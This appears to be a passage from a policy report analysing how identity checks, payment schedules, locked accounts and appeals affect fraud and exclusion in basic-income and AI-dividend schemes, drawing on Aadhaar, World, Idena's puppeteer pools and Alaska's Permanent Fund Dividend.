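The simplest safeguard is to check identity less often, and it has hardly been tested. The state of Madhya Pradesh planned to authenticate each household only once a year, using agencies with no connection to the ration shops, and then give it barcoded coupons to spend there. The Ideas for India article *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude* says the state "lost its nerve" just before the launch. Muralidharan and colleagues also suggest annual checks for people who always use the same shop.

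A universal cash payment would probably lose little money by checking recipients only once a year. Suppose 0.9 percent of recipients die each year and nobody reports the deaths. If the deaths are spread evenly between checks, each dead person's payments continue for six months on average, and the scheme loses about 0.45 percent of its spending. A recipient with worn fingerprints would have to get past the scanner once a year instead of every month, and staff would have time to visit anyone who failed the scan before stopping their money.

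## Does one account per person keep the money with that person?

Even when a fingerprint scan confirmed that the right person had come to a ration shop in Jharkhand, the dealer could still keep some of their grain. Networks that pay people for proving they are unique humans have a similar problem and fewer defences, because they usually have no state register, bank or court to rely on. They are now fairly good at limiting each person to one account, but much worse at making sure that person gets the money.

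### Counting people without a state register

World enrols people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb, as Buterin's 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* explains. A phone app first creates a secret code and a public code, as with a personhood credential. The person then looks into the Orb while holding up a QR code that contains the public code. If the Orb detects a living human whose irises don't match those of anyone already enrolled, it approves a numerical summary of the iris pattern, and the person has a World ID.

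This works only if every Orb submits summaries of real irises. A manufacturer that cheated or was hacked could produce iris summaries for any number of people who don't exist. Deduplication wouldn't catch them, because an invented iris matches nobody. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) makes the same point about national systems such as Aadhaar, where a corrupt official with a registration device could enrol made-up fingerprints. Buterin suggests keeping a private record of which Orb issued each ID, so that the network can cancel every ID from a bad Orb. That would also cancel the IDs of any real people who had enrolled there.

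Other networks rely on members to vouch for each other. Santens recommended one of these, Proof of Humanity. Another, BrightID, holds video calls where members confirm that they have met, then analyses the web of connections between them. Fake accounts can vouch for each other endlessly, but they should have few links to members the network already trusts.

An attacker can get around vouching by making real friends under several names. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reviewed seven projects, four of which relied mainly on vouching, and found no evidence that it could withstand several kinds of attack at once. Someone who joined enough small groups with no members in common could slowly accumulate identities. Vouching also shuts out people who don't know a member. Duniter, a French-based project that pays members in its own currency, requires five existing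 members to vouch for each newcomer. It began in 2013, and by September 2020 only 2,801 people held the currency.

The third approach is to test everybody at the same time. Ford's version is the "pseudonym party", a regular public gathering where each person receives one anonymous digital token. Organisers close the doors at a fixed time, then scan one code for each person who leaves the room. Anyone present can film the process and compare the number of people with the published list of tokens. Gatherings in different cities have to close their doors simultaneously so that nobody can attend two. The method depends only on people being unable to be in two places at once, so nobody has to show a document or have their eyes scanned.

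Corrupt organisers could still invent a gathering and support it with faked video. Ford would counter this by sending randomly chosen members to other cities as secret witnesses. Including everyone who is entitled is harder. A gathering at noon in one country takes place at 3 a.m. in another, and a nurse on shift or a prisoner can't attend. Ford suggests varying the times and letting people who have to work prove where they were with location tracking, but the tracking gives up some of the privacy that the gathering was meant to protect.

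Idena, the cryptocurrency network that puppeteers came to dominate, tested its users online with picture puzzles that had to be easy for people and hard for software. In 2020, according to Siddarth and colleagues, people solved about 95 percent of the puzzles and the best AI systems solved between 60 and 76 percent. AI has since become so much better at interpreting images that a new network would be unwise to rely on such a test.

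How these methods compare depends a lot on what the person comparing them values. Ford judges each approach on inclusion, equality, security and privacy, and finds that only pseudonym parties, which he helped invent, can satisfy all four. He admits that it is unfair to judge other systems by goals their designers may not have had. He says biometric systems fail on privacy because they need a searchable database of everyone's biometric data. Buterin thinks storing iris summaries leaks little information, and rates special scanners "fairly high" on privacy. He was more worried about systems that rely on ordinary phone cameras, and in July 2023 he thought they had perhaps one or two more years before fakes became too good. He would start with biometrics and gradually build a vouching network on top.

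Buterin also reported in 2023 that neither World nor Proof of Humanity was seeing many deepfake attacks, because attackers could easily hire low-paid workers to sign up instead.

### Paying people with their own money

Ford asks how anyone could stop a rich organisation from secretly hiring people to attend a pseudonym party and hand over their tokens. He is discussing online voting, where the organisation would have to keep spending money to buy influence. If each token also brought in an income, that income could pay for the hiring, so an organiser wouldn't need to be rich.

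Suppose a scheme pays $100 a month to everyone who attends a monthly gathering. An organiser borrows $1,000 and pays 50 people $20 each to attend and hand over their tokens. The tokens bring in $5,000, enough to hire 250 people for the next gathering. Those 250 tokens bring in $25,000, enough to hire 1,250 people. By the fifth gathering the organiser could be hiring 31,250 people, all paid out of income meant for them or for earlier recruits. These numbers are invented, not Ford's, but they show why a regular income makes the attack self-financing. If the scheme pays r per person and the organiser pays each recruit w, the operation can grow by a factor of r/w each round.

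The attack stops growing when the organiser runs out of people who will accept $20. Anyone who knows the token is worth $100 and can collect the money without help should refuse. The organiser's margin, r − w, therefore depends on how many people don't know what they are giving up, can't collect it themselves or are too frightened to refuse. If competition between organisers raised the payment to $95, they would be running little more than a collection service with a 5 percent fee.

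Unlike the false claimants in the earlier model, hired participants don't add claims, so they don't raise the scheme's cost. The loss is leakage, because the scheme pays the right person but someone else ends up with the money.

Ford describes a defence against vote-buying. Each attendee goes alone into a curtained booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fakes that look the same. The attendee can give a fake to the buyer and use the real one in secret. The buyer can't tell whether the vote counted, so they have little reason to pay for it.

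A fake token wouldn't protect an income. Whoever held it would learn it was fake on the first payday if no money arrived, and if money did arrive, the token would be a duplicate claim.

### How puppeteers took over Idena

In 2020, when Idena had about 4,000 accounts, Siddarth and colleagues warned that its rewards might not be enough to prevent a market in identities. One of them, Paula Berman, later co-wrote the study by Ohlhaver and colleagues that documented what happened.

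Every one to three weeks, members took a test in which they had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe the reward as about $2 to $14 for 30 minutes' work. The median between January 2020 and May 2022 was $14 a round, though a rising token price once pushed the reward to $98. Their hourly wage estimate of $6.40 to $56 assumes that a round took only 15 minutes. If it took 30, the range would be $3.20 to $28. Even $3.20 an hour was more than their estimates of the median wage in Russia ($2.18) and Indonesia ($0.72), two of the countries where they confirmed that puppeteers were operating, so a puppeteer could pay the local wage and keep the rest.

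In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's developers about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to take the tests. Some operators gave recruits modified software that hid the secret key controlling the account, so the recruits may not have known they had anything to sell. Idena put warnings on the test pages, but hardly anyone reacted and the pools kept growing.

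In March 2021 the network began letting accounts officially join a pool, whose operator could then run the necessary software for them without having their keys. This was meant to help people who found the technology a nuisance, but it also made puppeteering easier, because an operator with 500 accounts now needed to run only one copy of the software instead of 500. Between June 2021 and May 2022 the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62 to 27 percent. Some of the concentration therefore resulted from Idena's own rules, and another network might avoid that part.

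| Accounts in May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In small pools (up to about 15 accounts) | About 12% | About 12% | About 9% |
| In larger pools | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |
| *Of which the 23 main operators* | *At least 40%* | *About 48%* | *Under 2.4%* |

The 23 operators made up less than 0.6 percent of the separate participants Ohlhaver and colleagues could distinguish, and the three largest controlled about 19 percent of accounts and 24 percent of rewards. The voting column is so different because Idena gave each pool a single vote. That let the independent members change the rules in 2022, before the puppeteers drove everyone else away.

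Ohlhaver and colleagues identified the operators by manually examining the 31 pools that had exceeded 100 accounts at any point. They looked for signs that one person held the keys to many accounts, such as dozens of accounts making the same transaction at the same moment, or sending the pool operator money they had earned before joining. All 31 pools had such signs, although the signs were less clear in two of them. The researchers treated pools as one operation if money had moved between them, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 operators.

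This method probably understates the concentration. It would count one person as two operators if that person kept two pools' money separate or moved it through an exchange. It would also miss a puppeteer who kept accounts out of pools to make them look independent. The researchers also did not examine 84 medium-sized pools, which held another 21.5 percent of accounts and had similarly low balances, as if someone were regularly emptying them.

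It could also overstate the harm. A transfer between two pools might have been a loan or a sale. Members might have willingly shared their keys with someone they trusted. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this is unlikely because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from customers, which they would expect if thousands of people had made such a deal. This inference is reasonable but indirect. Their best direct evidence is that two operators, with about 14 percent of accounts between them, admitted paying people to take the tests.

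The 48 percent is the share of rewards that the operators controlled before paying their workers. Nobody outside the pools knows how much the operators passed on. Ohlhaver and colleagues assume that workers received at least the local wage, but they found an Egyptian operator's video of children taking part and could not establish whether anyone had paid the children.

In a few rare cases, puppets seem to have fought back. One operator complained in the community chat that somebody had stolen the pool's balance. The transactions suggested that a member had got hold of the key to their own account, cancelled the account, and taken the locked savings and some of the pool's money.

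### World's record to late 2026

World is much bigger than Idena, which peaked at 15,778 accounts. It had scanned 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. By July 2026 more than 39 million people had joined and Orbs had scanned more than 18 million of them, according to Eightco (2026), an investment company that owns World's tokens. If these figures are right, World scanned about 8 million more people in 18 months. At that rate, scanning everyone alive today would take about 1,500 years.

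The payments have been small, about $120 a year in 2023, and the project has no fund that could raise them to a proper income. Its white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, says a global basic income would need "a separate funding source", such as a share of an AI company's profits. World has raised money by selling tokens to investors, including $135 million in May 2025 and $52.5 million in July 2026. If it had given both sums to the 18 million people it had scanned, each would have received about $10.

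World's recent growth plans have little to do with income. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes a new app for logging in to other companies' services. In October World began offering businesses a way to check that people on Zoom calls are not deepfakes, and it will put Orbs in clients' offices to enrol their staff. Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026) points out that some of the first firms to try this, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's tokens.

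The clearest evidence of account sales is still the black market of 2023. In the simple sale Buterin describes, the seller goes to the Orb and holds up the buyer's QR code instead of their own. The scan is genuine, but the buyer controls the account from the start. Buterin thought most people had never heard of World and would do this for $30.

No one knows how many of the 18 million accounts someone other than the original owner now controls. The total is the number of people an Orb has scanned, and a sold account looks the same as any other.

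Buterin thinks the best remedy is to let people return to an Orb and cancel their old ID. Nobody would pay much for an account that the seller could take back the next day. A basic income would even help, because it would give people a reason to find out what their ID was worth and reclaim it. But this only works if sellers know they can do this and can get to an Orb.

World's white paper promised this, but Ohlhaver and colleagues found that it was still not available in December 2023. Salmon (2026) reports in *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* that an upgrade in April 2026 added account recovery and a way to replace the keys that control an account. How much this helps a seller depends on what recovery requires. The seller can reclaim the account if recovery requires the original person's iris, but if a backup code is enough, the buyer may have that code.

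Orbs may also become harder to reach in the places where people are most likely to sell. The crypto news site Coinlive reports that World plans to concentrate on a few cities in countries such as the United States, Germany and Japan, and to cut back elsewhere. World also wants 95 percent of Orb operations to be self-service by the end of 2026. Without an attendant, nobody would be there to notice a line of people all holding up QR codes from the same stranger, although an attendant might take a bribe to ignore them.

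Regulators have objected to both the scans and the payments. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there in March 2024. That December the Bavarian authority, which supervises the project for the European Union, told World to give people a proper way to delete their iris data. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete Kenyans' biometric data. Brazil's decision matters most for redistribution. In January 2025 its national data protection authority barred World from paying people for iris scans because it was concerned that money could undermine free consent, especially for people who badly need it.

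If other countries took Brazil's view, a private network could scan people or pay them, but it would struggle to make the scan a condition of payment. A government can avoid this problem by passing a law, as India did when it required Aadhaar for welfare. Recipients may have no more choice, but they can challenge the law in court or vote against the people who passed it.

### From $14 a fortnight to a living income

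Idena's results don't show that puppeteers would also end up with 40 percent of a national basic income, because Idena's members earned only a few dollars in a currency that few people had heard of.

Many of Idena's puppets didn't know they had an account. A government payment of $1,000 a month to every adult would be widely publicized, and hardly anyone would sell it for the price of half an hour's work. An Indonesian worker cheated by a puppeteer also had no contract and no office to visit, whereas someone whose state payment goes missing can report it, and the agency can send the next one elsewhere.

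Bank accounts also make this kind of fraud easier to detect and punish. Banks can look for the same signs that researchers looked for on Idena, such as hundreds of accounts sending money to one place at the same time, and they know their customers' names. Courts can jail the organiser. But neither detection nor punishment is guaranteed. A puppeteer who marches people to a cash machine leaves much less of a trail. Ohlhaver and colleagues also note that the big pools they could locate were in countries with weak rule of law. Such countries might want a basic income as much as any other.

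The small size of the payments is a less convincing reason to dismiss Idena. At $14 every two weeks, a member would have made about $30 a month, or 16 percent of average earnings in Indonesia at the end of 2022. Members probably gave away that much more because of ignorance and the difficulty of turning tokens into local money than because the reward was small.

So people will guard a larger payment if they understand it and can afford to wait for it. Someone facing eviction may still prefer $3,000 today to $12,000 over the next year. Lenders in South Africa have long taken borrowers' social grant cards and PINs as security for loans. The borrowers know what the cards are worth, but hand them over because they need the cash.

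A state can refuse to enforce such deals and let recipients redirect their payments at any time, which is the legal equivalent of cancelling a World ID. This should deter ordinary buyers, who would risk losing their $3,000 after a month, but it would not deter a buyer who is prepared to hurt the seller. Buterin describes such a case, in which someone buys an ID and threatens to harm the seller if it stops working.

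A larger payment makes threats more profitable. Someone who controls ten people's Idena tokens, at $14 each per fortnight, collects about $3,600 a year, while ten basic incomes of $1,000 a month would bring in $120,000. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a study of Italian towns where criminal violence against local politicians increased after their pay went up. The proposed explanation is that better-paid politicians cost more to bribe, so criminals turned to force. Recipients who have learned to value their payments could likewise be threatened instead of paid off.

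Someone can take another person's benefits even in existing systems with names, banks and courts. In 2011 a landlord in Philadelphia found four disabled adults locked in a basement by a woman who had been collecting their Social Security payments. She had held other victims in several states over about ten years, and a federal court later sentenced her to life in prison. Each payment was for a real person who was entitled to it. Such extreme cases are rare, but a relative or partner who quietly takes the money is much harder to detect, and the victim may depend on that person for care.

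A gang can file ten thousand false claims from one room, but it can't easily watch ten thousand real people, so coercion is harder to scale up than inventing identities. A reliable count of real people solves most of the treasury's problem, because it limits the bill to one payment per person. Protecting the recipients takes other measures. Staff at an annual identity check could see each person alone, as in Ford's booth, and ask who spends the money. If someone else does, the agency can redirect the payment within minutes, but the person at home who was spending it will notice when it doesn't arrive, and by then the recipient may need somewhere else to live.

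## How exposure differs between cash, dividends and compute shares

Politicians, AI companies and researchers have proposed paying people in cash, in company shares and in computing power. A thief can spend stolen cash the same day, may have to wait years to get money out of a locked share account, and can use up stolen computing power before anybody notices. So far, proponents of these plans have written far more about where the wealth would come from than about how to check who receives it.

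### Who would be on the list

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to them. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fill the fund. The passage Gardels quotes has no rule for checking who is a citizen or whether somebody has claimed twice. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the ideas as "early and exploratory".

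Under the bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales would give half of their stock to a public fund. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 "to everyone in America". That would take the whole $350 billion, the same amount as in the worked model, so spending any of it on health care or housing would reduce the payment.

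The summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, includes several checks on the companies. Anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI services would have to report it to the tax authority, and a company could not escape the tax by moving its headquarters abroad on paper. The summary has no equivalent check on recipients. It is also unclear who they are, because the summary refers to both "everyone in America" and "the American people", while Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes them as taxpayers. The government has a list of taxpayers but no register of everyone who lives in the country. According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

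The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI, proposes by far the largest dividend. Under its plan, the government would charge for permits to run computing power and robots, and pay most of the fees to all American adults. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each* puts the payment at $45,000 a person in 2032 and $1 million by 2035, and mentions no identity check. The project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that its authors give something like the plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

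In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would receive a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help to create private wealth. He mainly wants to win public trust, and cites a poll in which only 7 percent of people expected the benefits of AI to be shared fairly. PoliticsHome's *Senior Labour MP Says UK Must Not Repeat North Sea Oil Mistakes* (2026) reports that he compares the gains from AI with Britain's earlier oil wealth.

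Sam Altman has supported all three forms of payment. He funded a study that gave people $1,000 a month. In 2024 he suggested on a podcast that everybody might instead get a share of a future model's computing power, which he called "universal basic compute". His only eligibility rule was that everybody would get some. Saunders describes his later move towards ownership in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*. By 2026 he was suggesting a public fund that would hold 5 percent of OpenAI and similar stakes in its rivals, according to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*.

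The investor Scott Stanford complained in The Information that none of the current plans explains how people would get their stake or be paid from it. That is mostly fair, though legislators often leave such details to the agency that runs a scheme. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists the institutions that would administer these payments among the things still to be worked out.

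Some of those details would change the risk of fraud considerably. A false birth registration would start to pay at once if children qualify, as Sanders intends, but not for 18 years if only adults qualify, as in the AI Futures Project's plan.

Exposure to fraud also depends on what triggers payment. Alex Bores, a New York legislator then running for Congress, proposed a dividend that would begin only if AI displaced large numbers of workers, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). If the trigger is a national employment figure, no applicant can fake it. But if Joan, the bookkeeper, has to show that AI took her own clients, the scheme will have the same weakness as pandemic aid for the self-employed.

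### Alaska's forty years of dividends

Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend has no income or work test, but Alaskans must apply for it every year. They must normally have lived in the state for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay, with exceptions for absences such as study or military service.

In 2024, 666,213 people out of Alaska's population of 741,147 applied for the state's dividend, and the state paid 624,489 of them $1,702 each, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Honest people also miss deadlines or misunderstand the residence rules, so the other 6.3 percent of applications are not a measure of fraud. A State of Alaska appeal decision describes a woman who took her form to the post office on a Saturday, too late for that day's postmark. The deadline was Sunday, when the office was closed, so the form got Monday's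 postmark and the state refused it.

Disputes over residence are harder to settle. In a case before the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, an applicant needed to have spent 30 days in the state over five years. Officials counted 28, but they had left out travel in 2023.

Most of the known fraud also involves real Alaskans. Brooks (2025), in *Pennsylvania man will plead guilty in federal court*, reports that the typical defendant is a resident who claimed a dividend while ineligible, and that fraud from outside the state is "relatively unusual". Alaska does not appear to publish an estimate of total fraud. In 2004 it was investigating hundreds of applications a year, according to an archived copy of *Fraud*, by Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend Division. Even 1,000 investigations would be 0.15 percent of the applications it now receives, but the number of investigations depends on how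 many investigators the state employs as well as how much fraud there is.

In early 2022, Adepoju Salako, the outsider in Brooks's article, obtained the details of seven real Alaskans and took over the online accounts they used to apply for their dividends. He then changed their email addresses and bank details, and made six of the applications appear to come from inside Alaska. The state caught all seven applications before paying out the $22,988 claimed, according to Alaska Native News' *Pennsylvania man pleads guilty, receives prison time for 2022 PFD fraud scheme*.

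Inventing a fake applicant is probably harder in Alaska, because the state has had most applicants on record for years. The weak point is real applicants' accounts, and in *2026 PFD Amount*, Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend Division warns of text messages that try to trick people into changing their passwords. The application system can also expose the details that thieves need. In 2019, the Associated Press reported, Alaska had to shut down online applications on the first day because applicants could see other people's names, addresses and Social Security numbers.

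The dividend also provides a rough test of whether bigger payments attract more claims. It rose from $1,114 in 2021 to $3,284 in 2022, and the next year applications rose by only 1.1 percent while the population hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because people apply months before they know the amount, and few would have expected another payment that large.

Alaska's penalties suit a recurring payment well. Anyone found guilty must at least repay the money and lose their next five dividends, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Report Fraud*. If an eligible Alaskan makes a false claim for an extra child, success brings in one dividend and a conviction costs five future ones. Even ignoring fines and prison, the claim isn't worth making if the chance of conviction is above one in six. This threshold is the same whatever the size of the dividend, because the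 penalty grows with it. But the rule does little to deter people who have left Alaska for good, and nothing to deter a stranger in Philadelphia, since neither has future dividends to lose.

### What a thief can keep

In the table below, officials are assumed to take six months to remove a false claim. In the third column, the first amount is for a national scheme paying $1,000 a year and the second is for one paying $1,000 a month. The other entries are judgements, because nobody has run most of these schemes.

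| Design | What a claimant must show | Value of one false claim | Ease of resale | Chance of recovery | Need for an existing register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, paid once a year | Residence or citizenship | $1,000 or $12,000 if payday comes before removal, otherwise nothing | Hard if recipients can redirect payments | Low once spent | High |
| Cash, paid monthly | Residence or citizenship | $500 or $6,000 | Hard if recipients can redirect payments | Low for invented people, better for real people paid twice | High |
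| Locked investment account | Residence or citizenship | Nothing until the lock ends | Hard, unless lenders accept it as security | High | Moderate, because checks can come later |
| Compute share that holders can sell | Perhaps only an online account | Up to $500 or $6,000, less the buyer's discount | Easy | Almost none once used | High |
| Compute share tied to its holder | Identity at each use | Whatever the thief can use | Hard | Almost none once used | High |
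| Global cash dividend | Being a living, unique person | $600, if it pays $1,200 a year | Easy where courts are weak | Very low | High, but no common register exists |

In the model, if a scheme pays $1,000 a year, a false claim has to cost at least $500 to make to deter fraud. If it costs $200 to begin with, an agency might raise the cost to $500 by matching applicants to tax records and requiring a bank account in the applicant's own name. If the scheme pays $1,000 a month, a false claim has to cost at least $6,000, and a fraudster who can spend that much can hire an accomplice or bribe a clerk. The agency would then need to decide whom to pay mainly from records that existed before the scheme, and to find false entries in much less than six months.

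The AI Futures Project's dividend would be far more tempting to fraudsters. At $45,000 a year the minimum is $22,500, and at $1 million it is $500,000. It is hard to imagine a document or fingerprint check that would cost that much to defeat. But a clerk who sold a false entry would also have more to lose, since forfeiting five dividends of $1 million under Alaska's rule would come to $5 million.

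### Why a locked account can wait for a late check

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) distinguishes a basic income from universal basic capital, in which the government gives people assets and may restrict when they can sell them. The paper is about who controls the wealth rather than about fraud, but restricting sales is also a strong defence against fraud.

Suppose a scheme puts $1,000 a year into an account that nobody can touch for ten years, and each yearly check finds 30 percent of the remaining false accounts. Officials can close those accounts and return the money to the fund. Fewer than 3 percent of false accounts survive all ten checks. Each one that does holds $10,000, ignoring investment growth, so a fraudster can expect to collect about $280 per false account. If the scheme instead pays the same $1,000 in cash just before each check, the fraudster can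 expect about $3,240.

The government can also correct the mistake when it wrongly excludes a real person. If it closes Joan's account in the third year and she complains in the sixth, it can restore the deposits along with the growth she missed. The closure won't have left her short of money for food in the meantime, because she couldn't have spent the deposits anyway. Wrongly withholding money therefore does much less harm here than in a scheme people rely on to pay their rent.

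The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians offers a small precedent for such a lock. It shares casino profits among its members and keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up, according to Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*. Giving people assets also has some support in Washington. Vice President Vance has said that Donald Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*.

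But a locked account can't replace Joan's wages if she has lost her clients and needs money this month. Letting people withdraw early for hardship would give fraudsters a reason to invent hardships. A reasonable compromise is to lock the capital and pay out the investment income each year. At a 5 percent return, a false account holding $1,000 would bring in $50 a year.

Borrowing can also get around the lock. A fraudster who borrows $5,000 against a false account can spend the money before anyone discovers the fraud. Trammell and Ho mention that governments might restrict borrowing against a basic income, as US law does for Social Security. If the same rule applied to locked accounts, lenders would bear the loss, so few would lend.

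### Computing power cannot be returned

Compute shares, like cash, can attract thieves. Most thieves have little use for computing power themselves, but they can sell it to the many companies that want to buy it in bulk. An hour of computing is worth as much to these companies whether it comes from 10,000 strangers or a cloud provider. The thief may have to offer a discount, but any sale is profitable if the share cost almost nothing to obtain.

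A compute share may also be cheaper to steal. Fraudsters who use AI to file student aid claims still need a bank account or postal address to collect the money, but a compute share can go to an online account with neither. In the earlier example, automated applications cost $1 per success and collecting the money cost $100. If opening an online account costs $5 instead, each successful claim costs $6, far less than even a small compute share would be worth.

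The thief could also use the computing power to commit more fraud. If each fraudulent application costs 5 cents, a stolen share worth $1,000 would pay for another 20,000.

Stolen computing time is almost impossible to recover. Some stolen unemployment benefits were still on prepaid cards years later, but an hour of computing is gone once someone has used it. An agency can demand its value in money from a person it can find, and it can cancel whatever is unused. Issuing the share in small amounts therefore helps. If people receive a $1,000 yearly share in daily portions, each portion is worth about $2.74, and a theft that officials discover within a week costs less than $20. The drawback is that honest people couldn't save up for a large project unless the issuer let them keep unused portions, which would let thieves keep them too.

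A legal resale market would make theft harder to spot. Investigators found Idena's puppeteers because hundreds of accounts were sending money to the same place. If people can sell their compute shares, honest buyers will also collect shares from thousands of accounts.

Legitimate recipients could lose out as well. Yelizarova describes how Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Many people needed cash and didn't understand what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers. Czechoslovakia got better results after a public information campaign, though its economy was also more stable. Compute shares would be easier to value than the vouchers, because computing power has a market price that people can look up.

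The issuer could prevent sales by tying each share to one person, with a face or fingerprint check at every use. Unless the system was carefully designed, the AI company could then connect a name to every question that person asked, including questions about illness, debt or politics. A personhood credential would reduce this risk by proving that somebody is entitled to today's allotment without revealing who they are. But neither method stops Joan from typing in a stranger's requests for a fee. To catch her, the company would have to read her requests and guess whether they were her own.

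A ban on sales would also take value from people who have little use for AI. Suppose 60 percent of people want only a fifth of their share. If they can't sell the rest, 48 percent of the computing power goes unclaimed, and the company that promised to give it away can sell it instead. In the model, fraudsters took 20 percent of the money on an open register when officials removed false claims within three months. The ban could therefore take more from these recipients than the fraud it was meant to prevent.

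A better compromise would let people sell their compute shares only to the issuer, at a published price, with the money going to a bank account in their own name. This would bring back the bank's checks and remove the bulk buyers. It would also make compute shares very similar to cash. The remaining argument for the shares is that they would protect people who depend on AI if the price of computing rose.

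### Beyond one country's records

A national scheme can start with birth, tax and pension records, even if they are incomplete. A global scheme has no common register, and the same person may appear on more than one country's list.

Benzinga reports that under the AI Futures Project's plan, the US would send an average of $1,200 a year to about 4 billion adults in the rest of the world, or $4.8 trillion a year in total. China would be excluded because it would be having its own AI boom. In a rich country, $100 a month may be too little to attract much organised crime. In Indonesia, it equalled about half of average monthly earnings at the end of 2022, so far more people would find it worthwhile to make a false claim or use someone else's account.

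Governments might cheat too. If the US paid each country for every name on its list, a government that added a million invented people would receive an extra $1.2 billion a year. That government's own officials would be responsible for detecting the fake names and running any iris scanners.

One partial solution is to give each country a fixed sum based on an independent estimate of its population, and let it divide the money among the people on its own list. False entries would then reduce payments to other people in that country without raising the total bill. Countries would have less reason to inflate their lists, and it would matter less if someone registered in two countries. But people without papers, like many Ugandans, would depend on a government that may not recognise them.

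Yelizarova argues for a global dividend that would start with the poorest communities. This makes sense if the aim is to relieve poverty, but some of those communities will have the weakest identity records. She wants the law to give every person a claim to a share of AI's wealth, but does not explain how a fund would know whether it had already paid someone. Without a common register, a global scheme has to solve that problem before it can pay much. The identity camp's argument therefore applies much more strongly to a global dividend than to Sanders's.

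### Delays, account limits and appeals

A delayed first payment gives officials time to check a claim while they still hold the money. Alaskans apply for their dividend by the end of March, and the state usually starts paying in the autumn. Officials therefore had months to catch Salako's applications.

The delay helps only if officials use it to check claims. Suppose a scheme pays $1,000 a month but makes new applicants wait three months. If officials find a false claim in the second month, the fraudster collects nothing. If they take six months, the fraudster collects $3,000, or the full $6,000 if the scheme pays arrears for the waiting period.

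A three-month wait is also a serious burden for someone with no wages. Universal Credit's wait created the need for the advance loans that criminals stole. A government could avoid most of this by immediately paying people like Joan, who has years of tax returns, and delaying only those it can't match to any earlier record. Some of those people will be very poor, so they should be able to end the wait by visiting an office.

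Limiting how many people's payments can go to each bank account is cheap and probably worthwhile. The US tax authority already limits direct deposits to three refunds per account. If a usable account costs a criminal $100 and can receive 100 people's payments, the cost is $1 per person. A limit of three raises that to about $33, and a limit of one raises it to $100. These costs could deter some theft of a $1,000 dividend paid in monthly instalments, but they won't deter anybody from stealing $1,000 a month.

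Account limits also affect large families and carers who collect for several relatives, so a fourth payment to one account could prompt a phone call to the recipient instead of an automatic refusal. The limit would have caught a scheme that sent seven people's dividends to one account, but it would not catch a fraudster who controls several recipients, lets each keep a separate account and takes the cash afterwards.

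The agency also has to tell people that they are owed money. *The AI Dividend*, a 2023 proposal, would send the first payment to every US adult as a paper cheque so that the public knew about the programme. Someone who has held the cheque is less likely to sell the right to future payments for a few dollars, as Idena's puppets did. But the proposal would also limit administrative costs to 1 percent of payments, which is $10 per person for a $1,000 dividend. That $10 would have to cover the cheque, the identity checks and any appeals. It may be too little for someone with worn fingerprints or missing papers who needs a home visit.

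The difference between $1,000 a year and $1,000 a month matters most during appeals. When Alaska refers an application to its criminal investigators, it can't decide on that application or any later one from the same person until they finish. In the residence case, about nine months passed between the first appeal and the hearing. Waiting that long for $1,702 is irritating for someone with a salary. At $1,000 a month, a person who may have no other income would go without $9,000 over the same period.

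An agency could instead keep paying people until their appeals are over. Suppose it flags 1,000 people and, as in HMRC's use of travel data, about 590 turn out to be entitled or have their cases dropped and 380 are not entitled. Stopping everyone's payments for nine months would withhold $5.3 million from the 590, while continuing them would lose at most $3.4 million to the 380. Continuing is better if wrongly withholding a dollar does at least 0.64 times as much harm as paying a dollar to someone who isn't entitled. People who won their appeals would eventually receive arrears, which reduces the harm of withholding, but arrears wouldn't reverse an eviction.

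If everyone could keep their payments while they appealed, however, fraudsters would appeal too. Nine more months of payments would raise the value of a false claim from $6,000 to $15,000. The agency could limit this by continuing payments only for people who had already been on the list for some time and who came to an office in person within a few weeks. A fraudster who had invented a claimant would have to hire someone to play that person. Faster hearings would help even more, since an appeal that took one month would add only $1,000 to the value of a false claim.
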